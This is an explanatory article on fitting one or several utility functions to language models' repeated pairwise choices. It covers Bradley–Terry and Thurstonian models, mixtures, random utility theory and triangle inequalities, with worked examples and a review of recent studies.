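# One utility function or several: statistical model comparison on AI choice data

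## What does it mean to fit one utility function, or several, to an AI's choices?

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so economists and psychologists infer them from choices. Transport planners, for instance, record which commuters drive and which take the train, then estimate how much weight people put on time and cost. They use a discrete choice model, a formula for the probability of choosing each option from a finite list. Researchers have recently applied the same formulas to large language models. They ask a language model to choose between two options, repeat the question many times, and fit utilities to the answers.

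A language model often answers the same question differently each time, because it generates text by random sampling. Any fit has to account for that variation. One approach gives every option a single fixed score and treats the variation as noise around it. Another assumes several utility functions, each internally consistent, with different ones determining the model's choices on different occasions.

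### From repeated questions to win rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected answers of this kind from 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, some trivial ("You receive a kayak") and some not ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"). Each prompt showed two outcomes, labeled A and B, and asked the language model to reply with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. This is a forced choice, meaning the respondent must pick exactly one of the options shown and can't answer "neither" or "it depends". In most experiments they gave a language model each prompt ten times, then swapped the two outcomes and asked ten more times, for 20 answers per pair. The swap prevents a habit of answering "A" from looking like a preference for the outcome listed first.

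With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about them all. Mazeika and colleagues therefore started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, fitted utilities, and then added pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used sets of 50 items and asked about all 1,225 pairs in each set, under four wordings and both orders, with random labels in place of A and B. Some of their questions had little to do with what the language model likes, so the fitted "utility" is whatever number orders the options under the question asked. When they asked which of two cities has more people, a high utility meant that the language model's answers ranked the city as large. When they asked which of two people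 a runaway car should sacrifice, the person with the highest utility was the one the language model most often chose to sacrifice.

Suppose a researcher asks about three outcomes (receiving a horse, a kayak or a pet parrot) and gets the answers below. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | First option chosen, out of 20 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Horse against kayak | 15 | 0.75 |
| Kayak against parrot | 12 | 0.60 |
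| Horse against parrot | 16 | 0.80 |

A win rate is an estimate of a choice probability, the chance that the language model picks the first option each time it is asked. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 0.75, the win rate in most samples of twenty will fall between 0.55 and 0.95.

Classical choice theory starts from the simpler case in which answers never vary. A preference is then a relation between two options i and j, where the chooser prefers i to j, prefers j to i, or is indifferent. Preferences are complete if the relation covers every pair, and transitive if preferring i to j and j to k implies preferring i to k. A ranking is a complete and transitive order without ties. Three options allow six rankings, and ten allow more than three million. Infinitely many utility functions represent any given ranking of a finite set, because only the order of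 the numbers matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1.

When a language model's answers vary, we can instead say that it prefers i to j if it picks i more than half the time. By that definition, the preference order from the table is horse, kayak, parrot. The language model also picks the horse over the kayak more reliably than it picks the kayak over the parrot, and a statistical model of its choices is meant to capture that difference as well as the order.

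### One utility function with noise

The simplest statistical model for such a table is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option i one score u(i) and sets

P(i over j) = exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j))) = σ(u(i) − u(j)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between two scores gives a choice probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and analysts usually fix one score at zero or make all the scores sum to zero.

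The gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds. In the table, the horse beat the kayak 15 to 5, which is odds of 3 to 1 and a gap of 1.10. The kayak beat the parrot 12 to 8, which is odds of 1.5 to 1 and a gap of 0.41. Adding gaps multiplies odds, so under the model these two rates imply odds of 4.5 to 1 for the horse against the parrot, a probability of 0.82. The observed rate of 0.80 is close. If the horse had won only 8 times out of 20 against the parrot, no three scores could have reproduced all three rates. The model can fail because it has only two free numbers to match three rates. For 500 outcomes, it has 499 free numbers to match 124,750 rates.

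Analysts fit scores to the whole table using the likelihood, which is the probability that the model, with a given set of scores, assigns to the answers that actually occurred. For the horse and the kayak alone, if the two scores are equal and the 20 answers are independent, each answer has probability 0.5 and all 20 together have probability 0.5 to the power of 20, about one in a million. Because such small numbers are awkward, analysts work with the logarithm, here −13.9. A gap of 1 between the scores raises it to −11.3, and it peaks at just above −11.25 when the gap gives the horse exactly its observed win rate of 0.75. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make the sum of these logarithms over all pairs as high as possible. For the table above, they are about 1.44 for the horse, 0.38 for the kayak and 0 for the parrot, which implies win rates of 0.74 for the horse over the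 kayak, 0.59 for the kayak over the parrot and 0.81 for the horse over the parrot. Language models may give the same answer every time, so an option often wins all its comparisons. Its best-fitting score is then infinite, and analysts add a penalty or a prior distribution to keep the scores finite.

Mazeika and colleagues used an older relative, the Thurstonian model, which dates from 1927. It draws the utility of each option from its own normal distribution, with mean μ(i) and variance s²(i), and the option with the higher draw wins. The two draws are independent, which gives

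P(i over j) = Φ( (μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(s²(i) + s²(j)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the horse has mean 1, the kayak mean 0, and both have variance 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the horse wins with probability 0.76. Raise the horse's variance to 4 and the probability falls to 0.67, though neither mean has moved. The extra number per option lets the model describe an outcome that draws erratic answers whatever stands opposite it.

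Economists call a model Fechnerian if one increasing function turns every utility difference into a choice probability. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) describes these as the most widely used models for inferring attitudes to risk. The Bradley–Terry model is Fechnerian, and so is the Thurstonian model when all variances are equal. With unequal variances, the Thurstonian model is not Fechnerian, because the same difference in means can give different probabilities for different pairs.

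### Several utility functions

A mixture, in statistics, is a weighted average of probability distributions, with weights that are never negative and sum to one; Bierlaire, in *Mixture Models*, sets out the general form for choice models. Applied to a pair of options, with K utility functions in play, it reads

P(i over j) = w₁ P₁(i over j) + w₂ P₂(i over j) + … + w_K P_K(i over j).

Each term belongs to one component, also called a latent class because the data do not record which component produced a given answer. The weight w₁ is the share of choices that come from the first component, and P₁ is the choice probability under that component's utility function. In a Bradley–Terry mixture, each component has its own score for every option, so P₁(i over j) = σ(u₁(i) − u₁(j)), and the other components have the same form.

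Suppose one component of a mixture scores the horse 2 points above the kayak and another scores it 2 points below, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The horse then wins with probability 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.65. A single Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 0.63 gives the same rate, so the win rate of one pair cannot show whether one utility function or two produced it. The evidence has to come from how the rates of many pairs fit together, which random utility theory studies, or from answers that an analyst has reason to group.

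That grouping, the set of choices assumed to come from the same component, is called the panel unit. In surveys of people it is normally the person. For a language model it might be a single answer or a whole conversation, and this affects how often the model is expected to repeat a choice. Suppose a researcher asks the question about the horse and the kayak twice. If a component is drawn separately for each answer, the chance that the horse wins both times is 0.652², or 0.43. If one component governs the whole conversation, the chance is 0.7 × 0.88² + 0.3 × 0.12², or 0.55, though the horse's chance of winning each time is still 0.652. Chawla and colleagues draw a component for each comparison.

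### Four descriptions that are easy to confuse

People who say a language model has "several values" or "inconsistent preferences" can mean at least four things, and only some of those meanings involve more than one utility function.

The single-utility model above has one noisy utility. Its scores stay fixed, and each choice adds new random errors to them. The errors are independent across options and occasions, so an error that raises the horse's score on one occasion doesn't affect the parrot's. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), which concerns people's choices between lotteries, considers both this model and one in which the utility function itself is random.

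The alternative is a utility function drawn afresh for each choice. One draw may favour animals, which raises the horse and the parrot together, and the next may favour sport, which raises the kayak above both. A mixture with a few components is the special case in which the draws come from a short list, usually with some noise within each component. This differs less than it seems to from one noisy utility, because scores plus errors also assign a number to each option and so form a utility function for that one occasion. Im (2024) gives the general result in the slides *Stochastic Choice Theory (Ch 1&2)*: for a finite set of options, a distribution over preferences, a distribution over utilities and a random utility representation all describe the same choice behaviour. In that wide sense, even the Bradley–Terry model draws a new utility function every time. The models differ in how the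 draws vary, since one noisy utility varies independently for each option around a single set of scores, while a mixture's draws cluster around several sets. Economists use "random utility model" for any distribution over rankings, while Chawla and colleagues use it only for scores with independent, identically distributed noise.

When utility depends on an observed context, the analyst knows which utility function applies and doesn't need a mixture. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same pairwise questions to five language models in five framings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a video blog, and the bare question. Because they recorded the framing, they could fit a separate utility function to each. An approach with fewer parameters adds a term to the Bradley–Terry score for features of the particular comparison, much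 as sports statisticians add a home-field advantage to the strength of a team. But if the analyst discards the context labels, the context becomes a latent class. For example, if a language model picks the horse 90% of the time in one framing and 40% in another, an analyst who pools the two in equal parts sees a rate of 65% and may look for two hidden utility functions, although the framing labels would have explained the difference.

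An agent that cares about several values still has a single utility function if it always trades them off at the same rate, because its utility is then a fixed weighted sum of those values. Let V₁ measure how far an outcome serves safety and V₂ how little it costs, and let U(i) = 0.7 V₁(i) + 0.3 V₂(i). U assigns one number to each option, so it produces one ranking. With the gaps from the mixture example, +2 on the first value and −2 on the second, the weighted sum gives a gap of 0.8 and a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.69, where the mixture gave 0.65. The results differ because the weighted sum averages the scores and then converts the result to a choice probability, while the mixture averages the choice probabilities.

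### What the fits describe, and the question they raise

All of these are as-if descriptions. Chawla and colleagues say a language model has preferences only in the sense that its behaviour can be explained as if preference orderings had generated it, and they make no claim about mechanism. A good fit with two components does not show that the network contains two modules, just as a good fit with one does not show that it stores a table of scores. Mazeika and colleagues examined a network's internal activations, training simple predictors to recover fitted utilities from them. This is a separate line of evidence that win rates alone cannot provide.

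Whether researchers fit one utility function or several affects what people conclude. Mazeika and colleagues treat a well-fitting utility function as a sign that a language model has a coherent value system, which researchers could inspect for disturbing trade-offs. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user sees one sampled answer, not the average. If answers come from several utility functions, win rates can look stable even though individual conversations reflect different preferences.

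The question is whether one noisy utility function or a mixture of several better explains a language model's repeated choices, and how strong the evidence is. A higher likelihood cannot settle this, because the single-utility model is a special case of the mixture, with all the weight on one component. The best-fitting mixture therefore always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well. With 50 items, a mixture of five Bradley–Terry components has 249 free parameters, while a single Bradley–Terry model has 49, so some of the improvement may come only from fitting noise.

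## How well does a single utility function fit language-model choices?

One noisy utility function per language model predicts most of the forced choices that researchers have collected. Mazeika and colleagues began this work in February 2025, and several groups repeated it in 2026 with newer models and different options. The strength of their evidence for one utility function over several depends on what each group measured.

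### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a set of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They count 18 open-weight models in the text but list 28 in an appendix. These range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, so they could test how the fit changes as models become more capable. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects.

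The first check was whether the answers were complete and transitive. The proxy for completeness was a language model's average confidence when choosing between two outcomes. A language model that always answered "A" counted as undecided, because each outcome won in one of the two orders, for a win rate of 0.5. Larger models were more decisive.

The transitivity test used random triads of outcomes to compute the probability of a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. A respondent who flips a fair coin for every pair produces a cycle a quarter of the time. For the largest models, the probability fell below 1%. Part of that fall may come from larger models answering each pair more consistently. With the invented win rates for the horse, the kayak and the parrot (0.75, 0.60 and 0.80), the majority answers contain no cycle, but drawing one answer per pair produces a cycle with probability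 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.80, or 0.17.

They then fitted the Thurstonian model to each language model's answers and scored it on test pairs. They reduced the choice probabilities to hard labels, so a prediction counted as correct if the fitted utilities favoured the outcome that the language model chose more often. Accuracy rose steadily with the language model's MMLU score.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the fitted utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, came closer to the average utility of its prizes as models grew more capable. When asked free-text questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Predictors trained on the activations of larger models came close to the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities. The researchers concluded that coherent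 value systems emerge in language models, meaning that these systems appear with scale without developers writing them in.

Their appendices include robustness checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos and odd capitalisation, rephrased the question, replaced the labels A and B, and placed the question after long software-engineering logs. For each version, they refitted the utilities and correlated the means with those from the other versions. The correlations were high. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also left the means almost unchanged (correlations above 0.99). Other researchers dispute how far the results survive changes of order and framing. Because the checks compare mean utilities, they would not detect a language model whose answers mixed two rankings in the same proportions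 under every wording, since its mean utilities would agree across wordings just as well.

Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy figures aren't comparable with those from studies that ask about every pair, because their procedure favours pairs with similar fitted utilities, which are the hardest to predict. They also describe an optional last step in which the analyst takes the fitted utility model's high-confidence predictions for pairs that nobody asked about, adds them to the data as answers, and fits the model again. These added answers agree with a single utility function by construction, so they can't count as evidence for one.

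### Fits to newer models

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, avoided selective sampling by asking about every pair of scenarios. He wrote three scenarios for each of 48 teaching principles, which a panel of education experts had helped to formulate. One scenario follows the principle, one is neutral and one contradicts it. The 144 scenarios make 10,296 pairs, and he put each pair to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten times in German, five times in each order.

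The Thurstonian model matched GPT-5.1's majority choice on 9,554 of 10,296 pairs (92.79%). Autenrieth tested the model on the same pairs he used to fit it, which usually overstates accuracy. The effect is probably small here, because the model has only 286 free parameters (144 means and 144 variances, minus two that only set the zero and the scale) and was fitted to 10,296 win rates. He also found 22 cycles among 10,000 random triads.

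He asked GPT-5.1 about every pair of scenarios, ten times each. It gave the same answer all ten times in 7,606 of the 10,296 pairs (about 74%) and split five to five in 1,018 (about 10%). An even split would also result if the model always chose the same letter. His summary table implies a larger share of even splits, about 18%. Scenarios such as automatic adaptation for pupils with impaired sight had high utilities, and presenting Western culture as superior had the lowest. Many pairs set an attractive scenario against a repellent one, and almost any sensible ranking would predict those choices.

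In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a separate Thurstonian ranking for each of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on each of four sets of outcomes. They then tested each ranking's predictions on choices left out of the fit. Three sets described saving a number of people of a given religion, people of a given country, or animals of a given species. The fourth consisted of political policies. Across the 28 rankings, held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000. Average accuracy was highest for religions (0.986) and lowest for policies (0.921). Numerical outcomes may be easier to order, since models usually prefer saving more lives to saving fewer.

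Zhou and Ackerman mainly wanted to know whether these utilities affect anything besides answers to choice questions. They asked each language model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. For each comparison, they wrote two prompts that were identical except that one promised an outcome from the top third of the language model's own ranking and the other promised an outcome from the bottom third. Three language-model judges, who did not see the promised outcomes, then compared the two pieces.

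The piece tied to the outcome the model preferred won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a reliable gain. Urging the model to do well raised the win rate to 76.8% and gave a reliable gain in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect better work. Larger gaps in fitted utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing.

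This finding seems to conflict with the free-text results of Mazeika and colleagues, but the two experiments gave models different tasks. A language model that names the painting it would save is still choosing among options, whereas the competition offered the preferred outcome as a reward for unrelated work. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost. For the models they did test, a well-fitting utility function describes how they answer choice questions but provides little information about what motivates them in other tasks. The same would be true of a mixture of utility functions that fitted even better.

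### Utilities read from token probabilities

With open-weight models, researchers can read choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. Before a language model produces a token, a word or piece of a word, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/τ),

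where u(i) is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the formula of a logit choice model. Adding independent random errors from a Gumbel distribution, scaled by τ, to the logits and picking the largest total gives the same probabilities. If a language model must answer with a single token, "A" or "B", an analyst can therefore read the gap in utility directly from the gap in logits.

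This equivalence holds for any probabilities that a single prompt produces, so it can't show that a language model has one stable utility function. The test is whether the scores stay the same from one prompt to the next. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between financial portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They recorded logits for the seven open-weight models and mostly sampled repeated answers for the five proprietary ones. They computed six indices, each from 0 to 1, where 1 means full agreement with an axiom of choice theory.

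| Index | What it checks | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the labels offered | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with higher return and lower risk is likelier to win | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Preference changes gradually as a portfolio improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
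| Transitivity | Preferences over three portfolios contain no cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models ordered portfolios sensibly, but the strength of their preferences depended on how the options were presented. On the last index, a value of 0.5 for a single comparison means adding the worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. Google's Gemma 4 averaged 0.122. Models that favoured one label when both portfolios were identical also tended to do badly on this index.

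Logit models with one fixed set of scores require the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added, so these results are evidence against the simplest single-utility model. They are weak evidence for several utility functions. If a language model drew its utility function from a fixed mixture, the first two options could lose only as much probability as the third gained. When the third option is a worse portfolio that the model almost never picks, a mixture would barely change the other two probabilities, though the odds could still change a lot if one of those probabilities was already tiny. A large shift in the probabilities would mean that the scores depend on the menu.

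To estimate risk attitudes, Buchanan and Foster averaged each logit gap with the gap after swapping the options, which cancelled out any preference for a label. They then fitted the utility V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return and R is the squared standard deviation plus the squared return. The two fitted parameters are β, which measures risk aversion, and κ, which converts utility into logits. Every language model was risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. With β at 0.003, a language model chooses a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation over one with 6% and 10%, but at 0.011 it chooses the safer one.

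For the open-weight models, this small quadratic formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variance in the logit gaps. This is stronger evidence for a single utility function than high accuracy would be, because the formula has to match the strength of each preference as well as its direction. The fit was looser for the proprietary models, with pseudo-R² ranging from 0.425 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 0.886 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A quadratic formula may be wrong for those models, or their choices may involve more than one utility function. Fitting one formula can't show which explanation is right.

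### Is one language model one decision maker?

Economists often use a mixed logit, in which the weights on attributes such as price and comfort vary from person to person. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, argue that this makes no sense for a single language model. They asked models to choose hotel rooms for a user from 240 pairs that differed in price, view, floor and four other attributes, then fitted a logit with one weight per attribute. They reason that the network and the prompt stay fixed, so each answer is an independent draw from a single distribution, and the variation is sampling noise rather than stable differences between agents.

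Reusens and colleagues have to assume that one set of utility weights governs every choice under a fixed prompt, which is a stronger assumption than independence. Suppose a language model instead used one set of weights with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, drawn afresh for each answer. Its answers would still be independent draws from a single distribution, a mixture, but no single set of weights would describe them. The assumption may be true, but the fact that all the answers come from one network does not establish it.

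In experiments with hotel choices, the fitted weights changed greatly with what the prompt said about the user. With no information about the user, the weights for Gemini 3.1 Pro implied a willingness to pay about 849 Hong Kong dollars more for access to the hotel club. When the prompt said that the user was on a business trip paid for by the company, the figure rose to about 92,562 dollars. When it described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheapest room. The original prompt did not describe the traveller, so a model might weigh the attributes as if for a business traveller in one question and for a student in another.

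Reusens and colleagues did not test whether a model's weights change between dilemmas. They used a temperature of zero, which makes answers nearly deterministic, and attributed the remaining randomness to unobserved variation between dilemmas. Changing weights would be one source of that variation. The amount left unexplained differed by model, with a pseudo-R² of 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini. They also note that a habit of choosing the first option would violate their assumptions, and the fitted constant for Llama implies odds of about seven to one in favour of option A when the two rooms are identical. They dropped four smaller models, partly because the single-utility logit explained so little of those models' choices.

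### What accuracy leaves out

A mixture can score perfectly on the kind of accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues and Autenrieth report. Suppose a language model ranks the horse above the kayak above the parrot in 70% of its answers, and reverses the whole order in the other 30%. In every pair, the option that is higher in the more common ranking then wins 70% of the time. The majority answers follow that ranking, contain no cycle, and agree with a single utility function on every pair, so the misfit appears only in the probabilities.

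| Pair | Win rate under the mixture | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Horse against kayak | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Kayak against parrot | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Horse against parrot | 0.70 | 0.76 |

On a single scale, the horse's lead over the parrot is the sum of its lead over the kayak and the kayak's lead over the parrot, so the horse should beat the parrot more reliably than it beats the kayak. But under the mixture, all three win rates are 0.70. The Thurstonian model can't produce these rates either, whatever its variances. Thresholding at one half rounds all three rates to 1 and discards the evidence. Twenty answers per pair are too few to distinguish 0.64 from 0.70 on one pair, but small errors like this add up over hundreds of pairs.

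An accuracy below 100% is just as hard to interpret, because some misses come from chance. If a language model's true probability of choosing one option in a pair is 0.55, ten answers will favor the other option about 26% of the time and split evenly 23% of the time. Even a correct single-utility model would get some of those pairs wrong. Zhou and Ackerman's fits missed 5.6% of choices on average, which could be noise of this kind or a sign that one ranking isn't enough.

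Unanimous answers limit how different several utility functions could be. If a function that governs 30% of answers disagreed with the rest on some pair, ten answers to that pair would all match only about 3% of the time. So any functions with substantial weight must agree on most of the pairs where GPT-5.1 was unanimous. Evidence of a mixture would have to come from the remaining quarter of Autenrieth's pairs, which have little effect on the overall accuracy of 93%.

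None of these accuracy figures comes from comparing a single utility function with a mixture. Chawla and colleagues did attempt that comparison, which requires fitting both models to the same answers and scoring them on the probabilities they assign to new answers.

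## Which choice patterns can a mixture of rankings produce, and which refute it?

If a language model chooses from a mixture of rankings, drawing one for each answer and picking the option ranked higher in it, some combinations of win rates are impossible, however many rankings the mixture contains. Economists and mathematical psychologists worked out these limits while studying human choices. A single utility function with independent noise obeys the same limits, so win rates that break them are evidence against both models.

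### Random utility theory

In random utility theory, the chooser draws a ranking from a fixed probability distribution on each occasion and takes the highest-ranked option on offer. The probability of choosing option a from a menu A is therefore the total weight of the rankings that put a above everything else in A. The theory requires only that the weights be nonnegative and sum to one. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, showed that drawing utilities is equivalent to drawing rankings, provided that ties never occur.

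An observer sees choice probabilities but not rankings. Suppose a language model picks the horse over the kayak with probability 0.75 and over the parrot with probability 0.80, as in the invented table above. Let x be the probability that it picks the horse when offered all three. The model picks the horse over the kayak but not from all three only if the drawn ranking is parrot, horse, kayak. That ranking therefore has weight 0.75 − x, and since weights cannot be negative, x cannot exceed 0.75. The rankings that put the horse last have total weight 1 − 0.75 − 0.80 + x, so x cannot fall below 0.55. If x were 0.50 or 0.80, no distribution over rankings could produce these choice probabilities.

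Both expressions are Block–Marschak polynomials. For a menu A taken from the full set of options X, *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives the general formula

BM(a, A) = Σ (−1)^|B∖A| P(a | B), summed over all menus B with A ⊆ B ⊆ X,

where P(a | B) is the probability of choosing a from menu B, and |B∖A| is the number of options that B adds to A. Under random utility, the polynomial equals the probability that the drawn ranking puts a above everything else in A and below everything outside A. A probability can't be negative, so random utility implies that no Block–Marschak polynomial is negative. Block and Marschak established this direction, and Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts. If all the polynomials are non-negative, some distribution over rankings produces the data. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random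 Utility Models* (2020) notes that Falmagne's proof constructs such a distribution.

To compute the polynomial for a menu, an analyst needs choice probabilities from every larger menu that contains it. Researchers who ask language models only about pairs never collect those probabilities. McFadden and Richter (1990) found a condition that works for any collection of menus. For any list of choices, such as "horse over kayak" and "kayak over parrot", with repeats allowed, the sum of their probabilities can't exceed the largest number of the listed choices that a single ranking can make. Under random utility, this limit holds because the sum is the average number of listed choices that a drawn ranking makes. Conversely, if the limit holds for every list, some distribution over rankings produces the data.

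### The triangle inequality

The simplest informative list is a cycle: i over j, j over k, and k over i. No ranking makes all three choices, so

P(i over j) + P(j over k) + P(k over i) ≤ 2.

For any mixture of rankings, P(i over j) + P(j over k) + P(k over i) ≤ 2. This is the triangle inequality for choice probabilities. Many papers write it as P(i over j) + P(j over k) − P(i over k) ≤ 1, which is equivalent in a forced choice. Every ranking also makes at least one of the three choices in the first version, so that sum can't fall below 1.

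A mixture can reach the upper limit. Suppose a language model draws one of three rankings, each with probability one third:

| Ranking drawn | Horse or kayak? | Kayak or parrot? | Parrot or horse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, kayak, parrot | Horse | Kayak | Horse |
| Kayak, parrot, horse | Kayak | Kayak | Parrot |
| Parrot, horse, kayak | Horse | Parrot | Parrot |

The horse beats the kayak, the kayak beats the parrot, and the parrot beats the horse, each two thirds of the time. These three proportions sum to exactly 2. The majority answers form a cycle, although each individual answer follows a transitive ranking. Condorcet described the same paradox in 1785 for majority votes among people with different rankings.

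Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show how a mixture of rankings in one person could produce a cycle. A doctoral student notices that his advisor prefers the alumni center to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni center, each in 20 out of 30 meetings. The advisor explains that she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and always picks the nearest meeting place. She ranks the places by distance each day, and the cycle appears only when the student pools the days.

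No mixture of rankings can produce a three-option cycle in which every win rate is 0.9. The rates sum to 2.7, and a ranking contributes at most 2 to the sum. If the rest of the answers came from a process that always followed the cycle, which contributes 3, that process would have to supply at least 70% of all answers.

One such process compares options on several qualities at once. If the three rankings in the table describe companionship, price and ease of storage, and the language model picks whichever option wins on at least two, then the horse always beats the kayak, the kayak always beats the parrot, the parrot always beats the horse, and the sum is 3. Chawla and colleagues give comparison on several dimensions, correlated noise and aggregation over several rankings as three explanations for intransitive choices, but they model only the last.

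Win rates can refute a mixture even when the majority choices contain no cycle. Another advisor in the story by Regenwetter and colleagues chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but the sum around the cycle is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings. If he ranked the places on each occasion, by distance or any other criterion, he would have to pick the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

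Satisfying the inequality is weaker evidence for a mixture of rankings when answers are noisy. Suppose a language model answers at random with probability α and otherwise follows a cycle. Each win rate is then 1 − α/2, and the sum falls to 2 once α reaches two thirds. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) checked the inequality on 20 language models in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, and caution that a higher sampling temperature improves the results for the same reason, by pushing all choice probabilities towards one half.

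### Six or more options

With up to five options, some distribution over rankings produces all the win rates if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequalities in both directions. Five options have ten triples, which makes 20 inequalities. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the companion article to *Transitivity of Preferences*, explains that the inequalities are no longer sufficient with six or more options.

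Choice rates can satisfy every triangle inequality and still be impossible for a mixture of rankings to produce. In one example with six options, A, B, C, a, b and c, each small letter always beats the two capitals of other letters, so b and c always beat A, a and c always beat B, and a and b always beat C. Every other pair splits evenly. All the triangle inequalities hold, with some sums exactly 2. But any ranking in the mixture that puts A above a must also put b above A and a above B, so b is above B. By the same reasoning, c is above C. At most one capital can therefore beat its own small letter in any ranking, so the win rates of A over a, B over b, and C over c can sum to at most 1 in a mixture. Here they sum to 1.5.

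The complete list of conditions grows very quickly with the number of options. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, six options need 910 inequalities, seven need 87,472, and eight need at least 488 million. Chawla and colleagues used sets of 50 items, and each set has 39,200 triangle inequalities. A clear violation of any one of these refutes every mixture of rankings over the whole set, but a mixture might still be impossible even if they all hold.

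An analyst can avoid the list by searching directly for a mixture that matches the win rates. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) represents each ranking as a path through a network. The path starts from the empty set and adds one option at a time until all are included. A distribution over rankings is then one unit of flow divided among the paths. A network for n options has n × 2^(n−1) links, which is only 1,024 for eight options but about 28 quadrillion for fifty. The method therefore makes exact tests possible for more options, but not for sets as large as those researchers use with language models.

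### A single utility function is also a distribution over rankings

Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" in a narrow sense, close to that of econometricians, who most often mean a fixed utility plus random noise, according to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*. A reader who takes their rejection of "random utility models" in the wide sense would conclude that no distribution over rankings fits, which would also rule out the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues propose.

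The narrow models are special cases of the wide one, because scores plus noise rank the options on every occasion. The Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the invented table earlier were 1.44 for the horse, 0.38 for the kayak and 0 for the parrot. With Gumbel noise, the horse ranks first with probability exp(1.44) / (exp(1.44) + exp(0.38) + exp(0)), or 0.63, and the same rule applied to the remaining two options gives the probabilities for second place. The percentages below compare the resulting distribution over rankings with two mixtures.

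| Ranking, best first | Bradley–Terry fit | Two opposed rankings | Condorcet mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, kayak, parrot | 37.5 | 70 | 33.3 |
| Horse, parrot, kayak | 25.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Kayak, horse, parrot | 17.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Kayak, parrot, horse | 4.2 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Parrot, horse, kayak | 11.1 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Parrot, kayak, horse | 3.9 | 30 | 0 |

The single utility function puts weight on all six rankings, while the mixture of two opposed rankings puts weight on only those two. You therefore can't tell whether a language model has one utility function or several by counting rankings. The difference is in the shape of the distribution. The Bradley–Terry fit has one peak, with less weight on rankings further from it, while the mixture has two separate peaks and no weight on the rankings between them.

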